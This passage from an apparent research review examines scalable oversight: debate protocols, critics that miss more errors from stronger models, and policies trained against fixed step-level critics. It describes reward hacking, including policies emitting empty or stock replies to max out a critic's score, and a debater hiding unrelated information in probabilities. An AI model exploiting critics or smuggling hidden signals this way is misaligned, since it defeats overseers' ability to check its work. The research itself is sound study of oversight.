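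A more basic limit is that the argument must exist in a form people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation may be short for a model but far too long to write out in steps that a person could judge. Recursion avoids writing out every step but brings back the obfuscation problem.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) raise a separate objection to the 2023 protocol in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Because the judge has to tolerate small errors in the predicted probabilities, a debater can adjust them slightly throughout the debate to convey information unrelated to the question, and still win with a correct answer.

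To use this protocol for step-level supervision, developers would need a policy that leaves no gaps in its reasoning and a critic that can redo any step and name a wrong one, which is roughly how generative critics already work. But the theorem assumes that the critic can predict human judgement of every step, so it doesn't cover a critic with blind spots. The judge's workload is a smaller obstacle, although someone still has to find the part of the transcript worth reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if debate can decide a problem at all, the judge needs to read only a tiny part of it, whose length grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

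### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, keeps the recursion but doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. The critic only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover, Alice, defends an answer to a yes-or-no question, and the estimator, Bob, supplies the probabilities:

1. Alice answers yes or no. Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws a random answer with that probability, and Alice receives a small payment if it matches hers.
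2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, about right or too low. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities. A rule fixed in advance turns it into a verdict on the claim, 1 for true or 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse, and if she said "about right", nothing. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
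5. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

Alice therefore profits by showing that Bob's probabilities conflict with each other or with human judgement, provided she is right about the direction of the error. The payments grow each round so that an honest Alice can recover her early losses if Bob's errors are exposed only at the end.

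The 100-step argument shows how this approach deals with obfuscation. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. When Alice lists the steps, Bob replies that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each step then has a 99% probability of being true, but the probability that all of them are true is still 0. Bob's estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing.

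Alice might then pick a step and say that 0.99 is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false, so she breaks even on average unless she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is. Bob wins without finding the flaw because his estimates account for how the steps are related, which separate scores leave out.

### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob can use the same reply to defeat an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but Bob says that the conclusion is false and that one unknown step is wrong. His estimates are still consistent, and each step's probability is off by only 0.01, so Alice can collect very little for exposing his answer even though it is completely wrong.

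Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the verdict with probability at most ρε. For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100, because the chain can be certain to fail even when each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong. Their example of a stable argument is one that concludes most studies support a drug because two-thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there are.

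The method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without stability, Alice may be unable to win with a true answer, but Bob can still keep her from gaining by lying. In a debate with d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice with a stable argument that she fully understands earns at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>. A policy that sometimes lies earns, on average, at most that amount times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus an error term that Bob can shrink with more computation. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are sound, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

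The original definition of stability contained a mistake that invalidated the main theorem, and the 2026 version corrects it. The corrected theorem still has gaps that matter for step-level supervision:

- **It does not cover a critic that is weaker than the policy.** Bob's strategy in the proof can call on Alice's own abilities at every stage, and it uses more computation than she does.
- **Each round can have only a few subclaims.** Bob's computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup> for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The debaters would have to divide a 100-step argument over several rounds.
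- **It proves that a good Bob exists but gives no practical way to build one.** The construction in the proof needs the true answers, which are what the debate is supposed to find.

A step-level critic based on this protocol would have to report how errors in different steps are related, instead of scoring each step separately. The policy would have to write arguments that can survive a few errors, which most step-by-step reasoning can't. In a typical mathematical solution, a single false step breaks the argument.

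### What a long chain costs to check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with a simpler procedure. Alice splits a claim and says which subclaims are true. If the split is too sensitive to errors, with ρ above an agreed limit, Bob wins immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend only on the argument's structure, so he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. The debate continues from that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

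If Alice's answer is wrong, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false subclaim, so a debate of d rounds catches her with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. This bound holds for every question, whereas the guarantee for prover–estimator debate holds only on average over many questions.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support a claim, when most do not. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must then be wrong or irrelevant, and a judge who checks eleven of them at random has a 96% chance of finding one. But if an argument is a chain of 100 steps and only one is false, the judge would have to check 95 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it.

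Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgements are the only way to learn about a step. For the 100-step chain, reaching the right verdict 95% of the time takes at least 90 judgements. Solving the problem three times and taking the majority answer doesn't help. A wrong majority requires only one false step in each of two chains, so a random check finds a flaw with probability 2/300, compared with 1/100 for a single chain.

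The bound doesn't apply to a critic that understands the steps well enough to know where to look. A mathematician reading a faulty proof may see at once which lemma is doubtful. How much obfuscation matters in practice therefore depends on how often policies write long arguments where even a capable critic can do no better than check the steps one by one. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs and reserving debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

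### Tests with trained models

Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) were the first to try to train language models through prover–estimator debate. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long passages. Stronger commercial models replaced human judges.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's probabilities remained erratic, even though its training directly rewarded accuracy. The smallest prover stayed close to the model it started from, and its average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate between 3-billion-parameter models, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

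Guan and Hou argue that the fault is structural, because the theory's incentives don't translate into something gradient-based training can learn. Their experiment can't establish this, because a prover that fails to split a claim coherently never creates the situation the theory describes, and larger models might do better. The debates were also short, and they did not measure obfuscation.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports more success with a simpler form of debate on mathematics problems. Training with an opposing critic and a weaker judge reduced reward hacking compared with training on the judge's scores alone. This is encouraging for errors that a critic can point out to a judge. However, the study measured whether final answers were correct, so its results don't show whether debate helps with errors that the critic can't locate.

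Guan and Hou recommend that later experiments use arguments with hidden flaws. To test for obfuscation, the experimenters would need to be able to locate flaws that the models can't. They could, for example, use claims about large numbers whose factors only they know.

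## Tests of fixed critics on errors made by stronger reasoners

The simplest way to measure how a policy's strength affects its critic is to have one critic judge solutions from weaker and stronger policies, with no training. Any change in the critic's miss rate must then come from the solutions. Song and colleagues paired small and large models this way but left out miss rates, which later studies measured.

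### Fifteen models in both roles

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both policies and critics. Each model wrote 64 solutions to each of 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Each model then judged a sample of every model's solutions without seeing the correct answers.

In mathematics, the critic Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger policy. Nearly all the critics followed this pattern in all three subjects. They also accepted a slightly larger share of correct solutions when the policy was stronger.

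Strong policies fail mostly on hard problems, so their errors might be harder to catch only because the problems are harder. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues calculated the TNR only on problems that every policy got wrong at least once in its 64 attempts. For each problem they picked one wrong solution per policy at random, so that every policy's errors came equally from the same problems, and they averaged the results over eight draws. This isolates the effect of the policy's strength, but it doesn't give the miss rate that a user of one policy would see, since that policy's errors would come mostly from the problems it finds hardest.

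Mistakes in the answer keys could exaggerate the decline. If the listed answer is wrong, a correct solution is counted as an error, and a critic that rightly accepts it is counted as missing that error. This would affect the results for strong policies most, because they are the most likely to find the true answer. Zhou and colleagues rechecked apparent errors with several programs and language models, but this finds only correct answers in an unusual format, not mistakes in the key. Still, a few bad keys are unlikely to explain a trend that also appears among the weaker policies and in all three subjects.

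As with the two invented policies earlier, accepted solutions can still become more reliable if the policy improves enough. Suppose the critic accepts every correct solution and these two miss rates hold for all of each policy's errors. If the weaker policy solves 50% of the problems, about 24% of its accepted solutions are wrong. The stronger policy must solve 72% of the problems to match that rate.

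### Why the errors are harder to catch

Weak policies often make errors that are easy to detect from the solution itself. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted those cases as even and gave a probability of 1. A critic can reject this solution without working out the right probability (13/18), because the solution contradicts itself.

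The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. The stronger the policy, the smaller the share of its wrong solutions that had any of these errors.

This supports the explanation, although GPT-4.1-mini is also a critic and may overlook more errors in a polished solution. The count covers all wrong solutions, not just those that critics accepted, so it shows that the mix of errors shifts before filtering but doesn't measure the share of blind-spot errors after it.

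Some strong policies also check their own work before they answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These phrases appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The newer models gained little from judging their finished solutions again, perhaps because they had already caught the errors they could. If so, an outside critic is left with only the errors that survived this first check, and a larger share of these will be errors that both the policy and the critic tend to miss. Self-checking probably explains less of the result for Qwen3-32B, which Zhou and colleagues ran with its long reasoning mode switched off.

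### Whether a stronger critic helps

Zhou and colleagues found that, on average, models that solved more problems were also better critics. They measured critics by balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, on which guessing scores 0.5. The relationship was nearly linear for problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10–30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 however capable the critic was. Even the best critics often failed to solve these problems, which led them to reject some correct solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of critics' errors, reports that a critic rejected 49% of correct solutions for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest.

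A model that can solve a problem won't necessarily judge other solutions to it well. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their balanced accuracy as critics differed by about 0.1.

The stronger critic, GPT-4o, had less of an advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as the policies improved, because both critics rejected a smaller share of the errors (their true negative rate fell). With strong policies, neither critic raised accuracy by more than about ten points. On reasoning about short texts, both rejected fewer than half of the strongest policy's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

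Weak and medium policies gained the most. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, using GPT-4o to filter both policies' solutions narrowed the gap between Google's Gemma2-9B and the larger, more accurate Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. On the same problems, filtering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 93.8% to 95.4%, which removed about a quarter of its errors.

These critics are weak by current standards. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with better ones, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and two Qwen3 critics that reason at length before giving a verdict. All three still caught fewer errors from stronger policies, though the decline was milder for the two that reasoned at length.

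### Olympiad proofs marked by experts

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) tested 29 critics on solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the leading models of 2025. The problems came from recent mathematical olympiads, and most asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked 42% of the steps wrong, counting a step as wrong if it was false, lacked sufficient support or depended on an earlier mistake.

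The weaker critics accepted almost every step. The published scores for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted 98% of correct steps and 90% of incorrect ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 97% of correct steps and 56% of incorrect ones. GPT-5 was the best critic, judging at least 78% of each kind correctly.

The critic Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first mistake in ProcessBench solutions but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The score is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on solutions with mistakes and its accuracy on solutions without them, so a critic that accepts every solution scores 0.

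Stronger policies are only one possible cause of this drop, because the benchmarks differ in other ways:

- **Problems:** Hard2Verify uses only olympiad-level problems, while ProcessBench also includes grade-school ones. Open-ended questions make up 78.5% of Hard2Verify and 10.3% of ProcessBench, so a critic can less often rely on knowing the final answer.
- **Marking:** Hard2Verify's experts also penalised steps that were true but poorly supported. They faulted one solution by Claude Sonnet 4 for citing a theorem without giving the estimate it needed, which a more lenient marker might have let pass.

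Some of the missed steps were clear errors. For example, Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as identical polynomials.

Comparing the three policies within Hard2Verify keeps the marking standard the same. The policies, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, also served as critics, and all three caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest policy, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, so this fits Zhou and colleagues' results. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, although GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions, so solving ability is not the only factor. The comparison is rougher than Zhou and colleagues' because one early mistake can make many later steps count as wrong.

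More reasoning helped the critics. The step-level score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. A majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic has to work through a proof in order, so one careful reading works better than several rushed ones.

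*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives a more general reason why repeated checks can fail. It assumes that each wrong solution has its own chance of being accepted by the critic. Suppose a critic misses half of a policy's wrong solutions, and a system accepts only solutions that pass five separate checks. About 3% of the wrong solutions get through if each has an even chance of passing every check, but 50% get through if half of them always pass and the other half never do.

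As in the earlier voting example, a majority vote makes a critic more likely to accept any error that it already accepts more than half the time. If Qwen2.5-72B's repeated judgements also missed 83% of Qwen3-32B's errors on average, it would accept at least 66% of those errors more than half the time.

Pandit and colleagues also found that each of the three models judged its own steps correctly more often than it had written correct steps. They conclude that critics may not need to be as powerful as the policies they check. But a critic can achieve this while missing most errors. A critic that accepts every step is as accurate as the policy, and it becomes more accurate if it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. If 60% of the steps are right, a critic that accepts 97% of them and misses 80% of the wrong ones still judges 66% of all steps correctly. Because each model checked its own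 steps, there was also no capability gap between critic and policy.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

A critic that solves the problem itself and compares answers will miss an error if it makes the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models are with

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

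Observed agreement is the chance that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, given the probabilities they assign to the options. Expected agreement is the level that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 75% of the time, their similarity is 0.28.

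Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and differences in question difficulty did not seem to explain the trend. But the similarity measure also rises when two models fail on the same questions and choose different wrong options, so it doesn't isolate shared wrong answers.

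*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. More accurate pairs agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company.

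Models can also share errors in specialised subjects. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

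These results suggest two reasons why a critic that compares answers misses more as the policy improves. The policy's remaining errors are on questions that the critic is also likely to get wrong, and when both are wrong, they are more likely to agree. Suppose the critic fails on half of the questions that a weak policy gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the policy on 40% of those. It then misses 20% of the policy's errors. If it fails on 90% of the questions that a strong policy gets wrong and agrees with the policy on 60% of those, it misses 54%. Zhou and colleagues largely removed the effect of difficulty by using matched problems, but shared mistakes may still contribute to the trend they found.

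Comparing answers can also make a critic too harsh on a stronger policy. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated less accurate models and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked right answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. Zhou and colleagues' critics, which read the whole solution, accepted more of both the right and the wrong solutions from stronger policies. Coherent reasoning may make critics more likely to accept a solution, correct or not.

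Critics also favour models that resemble them. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B judged the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Lu and colleagues found that more capable critics accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own model family, but slightly fewer from other families. A critic from a different developer is therefore a sensible choice, although the benefit may shrink if models keep becoming more alike.

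### Checking steps against given evidence

A weaker critic depends less on its own knowledge if it can look up the facts. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to check answers to questions that require facts from several passages. For a question about where a film's director was born, the policy would first state who directed the film and then where that person was born. The critic checks whether the passages support each step. If they don't, the critic explains the problem and suggests a correction.

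The critic raised the average accuracy of five small and medium-sized policies from 76.7% to 85.6%. The small critic also helped two stronger models, raising Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%. When these two models checked their own steps instead, their accuracy fell by more than two points.

The evidence that the critic helps the stronger policies is weak. Each policy answered 300 questions and got nine or ten more right with the critic, and GPT-5.4 mini did slightly worse with it on the hardest of the three benchmarks. The critic also suggested corrections as well as detecting errors, and in tests with smaller policies, these corrections helped much more than its explanations of what was wrong.

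The task suits a weak critic because the passages contained all the facts required, and checking a step meant finding a statement in them. A step in a mathematical proof usually has no such passage to check against. The results therefore support using smaller critics, however large the capability gap, where the evidence is available and each step is easy to compare with it.

### Missing ability or poor prompting

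If a critic misses an error but finds it when given different instructions, the original prompt was the problem. If no instructions help, the critic lacks the ability. These two cases can be hard to tell apart, because a strict prompt can make a critic reject flawed proofs without understanding what is wrong with them.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as critics of olympiad-level proofs that language models had written and experts had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the smaller models were at most about 11 points behind.

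Most of the gap came from accepting flawed proofs, which Naik and colleagues call a false negative. The open models did this 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models on average, but rejected correct proofs only 1.1 points more often. GPT-OSS-120B sometimes repeated a flawed argument and approved it. In other cases it supplied a missing argument itself instead of reporting the omission.

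The researchers then used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to search for prompts that would prevent these failures. They counted a success only if the critic's explanation matched a description of the error that GPT-5 Mini had written using a correct proof and the grading rubric. The search produced 12 prompts. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one prompt led GPT-OSS-120B to identify the right error. Because the critic tended to fill gaps in proofs, one of the most effective prompts told it to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

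This is strong evidence that GPT-OSS-120B could recognise most of these errors, but it doesn't make the set of prompts a reliable critic. The search used the same 140 proofs, and the strictest single prompt found only 108 of the errors. Some prompts also rejected many correct proofs, up to 37.3%. Even if each of the 12 prompts rejected only 10% of correct proofs, independently of the others, 72% of correct proofs would fail at least one prompt.

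Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search, which balanced catching errors against accepting correct proofs. The resulting critic judges each proof 12 times using eight different prompts, and accepts it if at least eight of the verdicts are favourable. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%, above that of the frontier models with ordinary prompts. The method led critics to accept fewer flawed proofs and reject fewer correct ones, so it did more than make them stricter. Voting seems to help more when the critic examines a proof in different ways than when it follows the same instructions each time.

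Prompting did not help every model equally. With the original 12 prompts, Qwen3.5-35B reported errors in only 90 of the 140 flawed proofs, and about 85% of those reports matched the known error. The model may be unable to find some of the errors it missed, but Claude Code had tuned the prompts for a different model, and other prompts might help it find more.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave critics the harder task of awarding partial credit. The researchers planted errors in reference solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions with marks from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale that penalises large disagreements more heavily, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking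 scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

The drop to 0.53 suggests that the critic lacks ability, because without a reference it has to work out what a complete solution requires. But better methods also helped when the reference was available. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible mark and then judge which argument was fairest. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63. A majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts left it at 0.45, though the attempts probably differed little because the researchers used a setting with little randomness.

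Planted errors can't show whether stronger policies are harder to check. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* argues that measuring a critic's blind spots requires the policy's own errors, since a critic may catch planted errors reliably and still miss the ones its policy tends to make. The source of the errors also made some difference in Ospanov and colleagues' tests, where the critics' agreement with the assigned marks was 0.07 lower when people planted the errors than when Claude Opus 4.6 did.

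These experiments suggest that poor prompting or too little reasoning explains many of the errors missed by critics that can already do the mathematics. These critics restate an argument and then approve it, or fill a gap the policy left without detecting it. Insufficient ability is the more likely explanation when a critic can't solve the problem and has no reference solution, or lacks a fact that the step relies on.

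It is less clear which of these explains the higher miss rate for stronger policies. TNR also fell when Zhou and colleagues told critics to solve the problem first or to grade the solution step by step, so the trend doesn't depend on one set of instructions. But these were general prompts, like the ones that Naik and colleagues improved on. Neither group tried targeted prompts on errors that weaker and stronger policies made on the same problems. That test would show how much of the rise from 32% to 83% could be reversed by better prompting.

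## Training a policy against a critic that does not change

In the previous section, the critics' verdicts had no effect on the solutions they judged. In training, the verdicts change the policy, so a rare error that the critic accepts can become the policy's normal behaviour.

### Failure without a capability gap

This can happen even when the policy is no better than its critic. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a PRM's scores as the only reward. One run used Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, which is as large as the policy, and rewarded the last step's score. The other used the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, a larger model specialised in mathematics, and rewarded the lowest step score.

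With the Skywork critic, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning. With the Qwen critic, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy stopped attempting the problems and answered only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The Qwen critic judged that sentence correctly, since it contains no mathematical error. The fault was in the reward, which penalised wrong steps but didn't require the steps to make progress towards a solution. Even a critic that caught every false step would not have fixed this.

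The researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 examination, keeping the mathematics the same, to find out how much of the Skywork reward came from wording. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

Accuracy stayed close to zero during training, so the other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning. The critic was probably rewarding other features that rewording doesn't change, such as the kinds of steps the policy included. The 43% is approximate, because rewording might slightly lower the score of any solution, and Tiwari and colleagues report no such test for the untrained policy. On ordinary solutions, rewording lowered the larger Skywork critic's score by only 0.02 on average.

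That small effect had made the critics look insensitive to style, yet the policy still learned wording that raised the score during training. A second test before training was also misleading. The researchers searched for 100 tokens that would raise a critic's score when added to a flawed solution. Against the small Skywork critic, the tokens raised the average score on eight new solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. Against the Qwen critic, the search failed, and the score fell slightly. Yet it was the Qwen critic whose reward reached its maximum in 100 training steps. The search could only add text to a solution, whereas the policy could leave the solution out.

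These problems were so hard for the policy that it wrote almost no correct solutions for the reward to reinforce. The runs show that training can fail without a capability gap, but they don't show how often it fails when the policy can solve a fair share of its problems.

### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this sum is the main reason training on step scores fails. An example from one of the paper's training runs is a solution with three steps of planning followed by six steps of working. The critic gives wrong steps negative scores.

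| Step | Critic's score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (working) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (working) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (working) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (working) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (working) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
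| 9 (working) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Training makes steps with positive credit more common and steps with negative credit less common. Under the sum, the policy learns to plan more and work less. It also learns to avoid step 4, which the critic scored at 0.90, because that step's credit includes the wrong steps after it. If the policy had stopped after planning, it would have received a total of 2.71, more than the 2.54 it received for the whole solution.

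Cheng and colleagues instead assign the lowest step score to every step up to and including the worst one, and zero to later steps. In practice they approximate this with a weighted sum that puts most of the weight on the lowest scores. The policy then becomes less likely to produce any of the steps that led to the worst error, much as it would if the reward depended on the final answer.

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the policy can raise it by adding easy steps, since any extra step with a positive score increases the total. If the reward is the minimum score, an extra step can only lower it or leave it unchanged, so the policy has an incentive to leave out hard steps. The same is true of the product when scores are between 0 and 1.

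The experiments showed both effects. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the critic was the same model after training on PRM800K, so there was again no obvious capability gap at the start. Training collapsed after 25 steps under the sum but remained stable for more than 200 under the minimum. The best version of the policy averaged 48.3% over five benchmarks, the same as a policy that Cheng and colleagues had trained on known answers. (They give its average as 49.3%, which doesn't match the five scores they list.) It also needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. So a policy can learn a good deal from a fixed critic before starting to exploit it.

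Exploitation began at step 270, when the critic's scores rose and accuracy dropped sharply. Every run that relied only on the critic ended this way. The policy answered problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, much like Tiwari and colleagues' policy, which also had a minimum-based reward. Cheng and colleagues explain that this type of critic scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect whether a solution follows. A rule that requires an answer would probably prevent this exploit, but it wouldn't stop elaborate wrong solutions.

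Adding known answers for a tenth of the training problems prevented the collapse and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that improvement came from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%, so the evidence is stronger for greater stability than for greater accuracy. Known answers didn't always prevent a collapse. In a run with a different policy and twice the weight on the critic's scores, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions, the critic didn't penalise them, and training collapsed within five updates.

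*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the critic a smaller role by rewarding correct final answers and using the critic's step scores only when every sampled solution to a problem is wrong. Without this restriction, training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the product of the Qwen critic's scores left it with 14.2% accuracy on MATH-500. With the restriction, accuracy was 39.6%, almost the same as the 39.8% from final answers alone, so on this benchmark the restriction mainly kept the critic's scores from lowering accuracy. The full method, which also credits steps differently, reached 41.6%.

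A second critic, Math-Shepherd, also scored the trained policies' solutions to hard problems. The policy trained on the product scored 0.51 with its own critic but only 0.03 with Math-Shepherd. The policy from the full method scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Each policy solved fewer than 2% of the problems, so the second policy's scores don't show that it reasoned better. But the first policy's scores suggest that it had learned to get high scores from its own critic specifically. Using a second critic from another developer can detect this with little extra work, as long as the two critics don't have the same weakness.

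### When reward rises while correctness falls

A policy can become more accurate even while producing more errors that the critic accepts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when accuracy falls instead, assuming that the critic accepts every correct solution and some wrong ones, and that the policy follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate.

Let A be the share of solutions the critic accepts, q the residual error rate and p the policy's accuracy. Since the critic accepts everything correct, p = A(1 − q). The reward A never falls under this kind of training. With a prime for the rate of change, accuracy falls exactly when

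A·q′ > (1 − q)·A′.

The left side is the accuracy lost because a larger share of accepted solutions are wrong, and the right side is the accuracy gained because the critic accepts more solutions. Suppose the critic accepts 50% of solutions and 20% of those are wrong, so accuracy is 40%. If training raises acceptance to 60% and 30% of accepted solutions are wrong, accuracy rises to 42%. If 40% of them are wrong, accuracy falls to 36%.

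Moya and colleagues identify two influences on the residual error rate. First, errors that the critic accepts affect each update in proportion to their share of accepted solutions, so an increase in these errors tends to lead to further increases. Second, different solutions depend on the same parameters, so an update that favours correct solutions over rejected ones may also make accepted errors more or less likely.

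The simplest case shows what this means for a stronger policy. Suppose that for some problem the critic accepts only two solutions, one right and one wrong, and that training can adjust the policy's preference for each solution separately. Moya and colleagues' general formula then reduces to

growth rate of log(accepted errors / correct solutions) = A(1 − A)(2q − 1).

Whichever solution is more common gains on the other. In terms of the critic's miss rate m, the error gains when

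m > p / (1 − p).

If the policy solves the problem 10% of the time, it will learn the wrong solution when the critic misses more than 11% of its errors. At 30%, the miss rate has to exceed 43%, and at 50% or more, no miss rate is high enough. A stronger policy therefore has some protection, but fixed critics also miss more of its errors. A policy that solves the problem 30% of the time would learn the right solution if the critic missed 20% of its errors, but the wrong one if the critic missed 50%.

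When the critic accepts many solutions, their variety also matters. In this simplified policy, a solution's growth depends on how common that exact solution is. Each time the critic accepts a stock reply, that same reply becomes more likely, while correct solutions with different wording don't reinforce one another. Real models share parameters between similar solutions, which reduces the difference, but the effect may still help explain why Tiwari and colleagues' policy settled on a single sentence.

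In simulations with simple policies, the share of accepted solutions that were wrong at the start determined how accuracy changed. Accuracy rose when the share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%.

Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits in a sequence, with a critic that checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits. By the end of training, the critic accepted 99.4% of answers but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had already taught the policy to copy the hint in some of its answers, so the experiment shows how training amplifies a known exploit but doesn't show how a policy discovers one.

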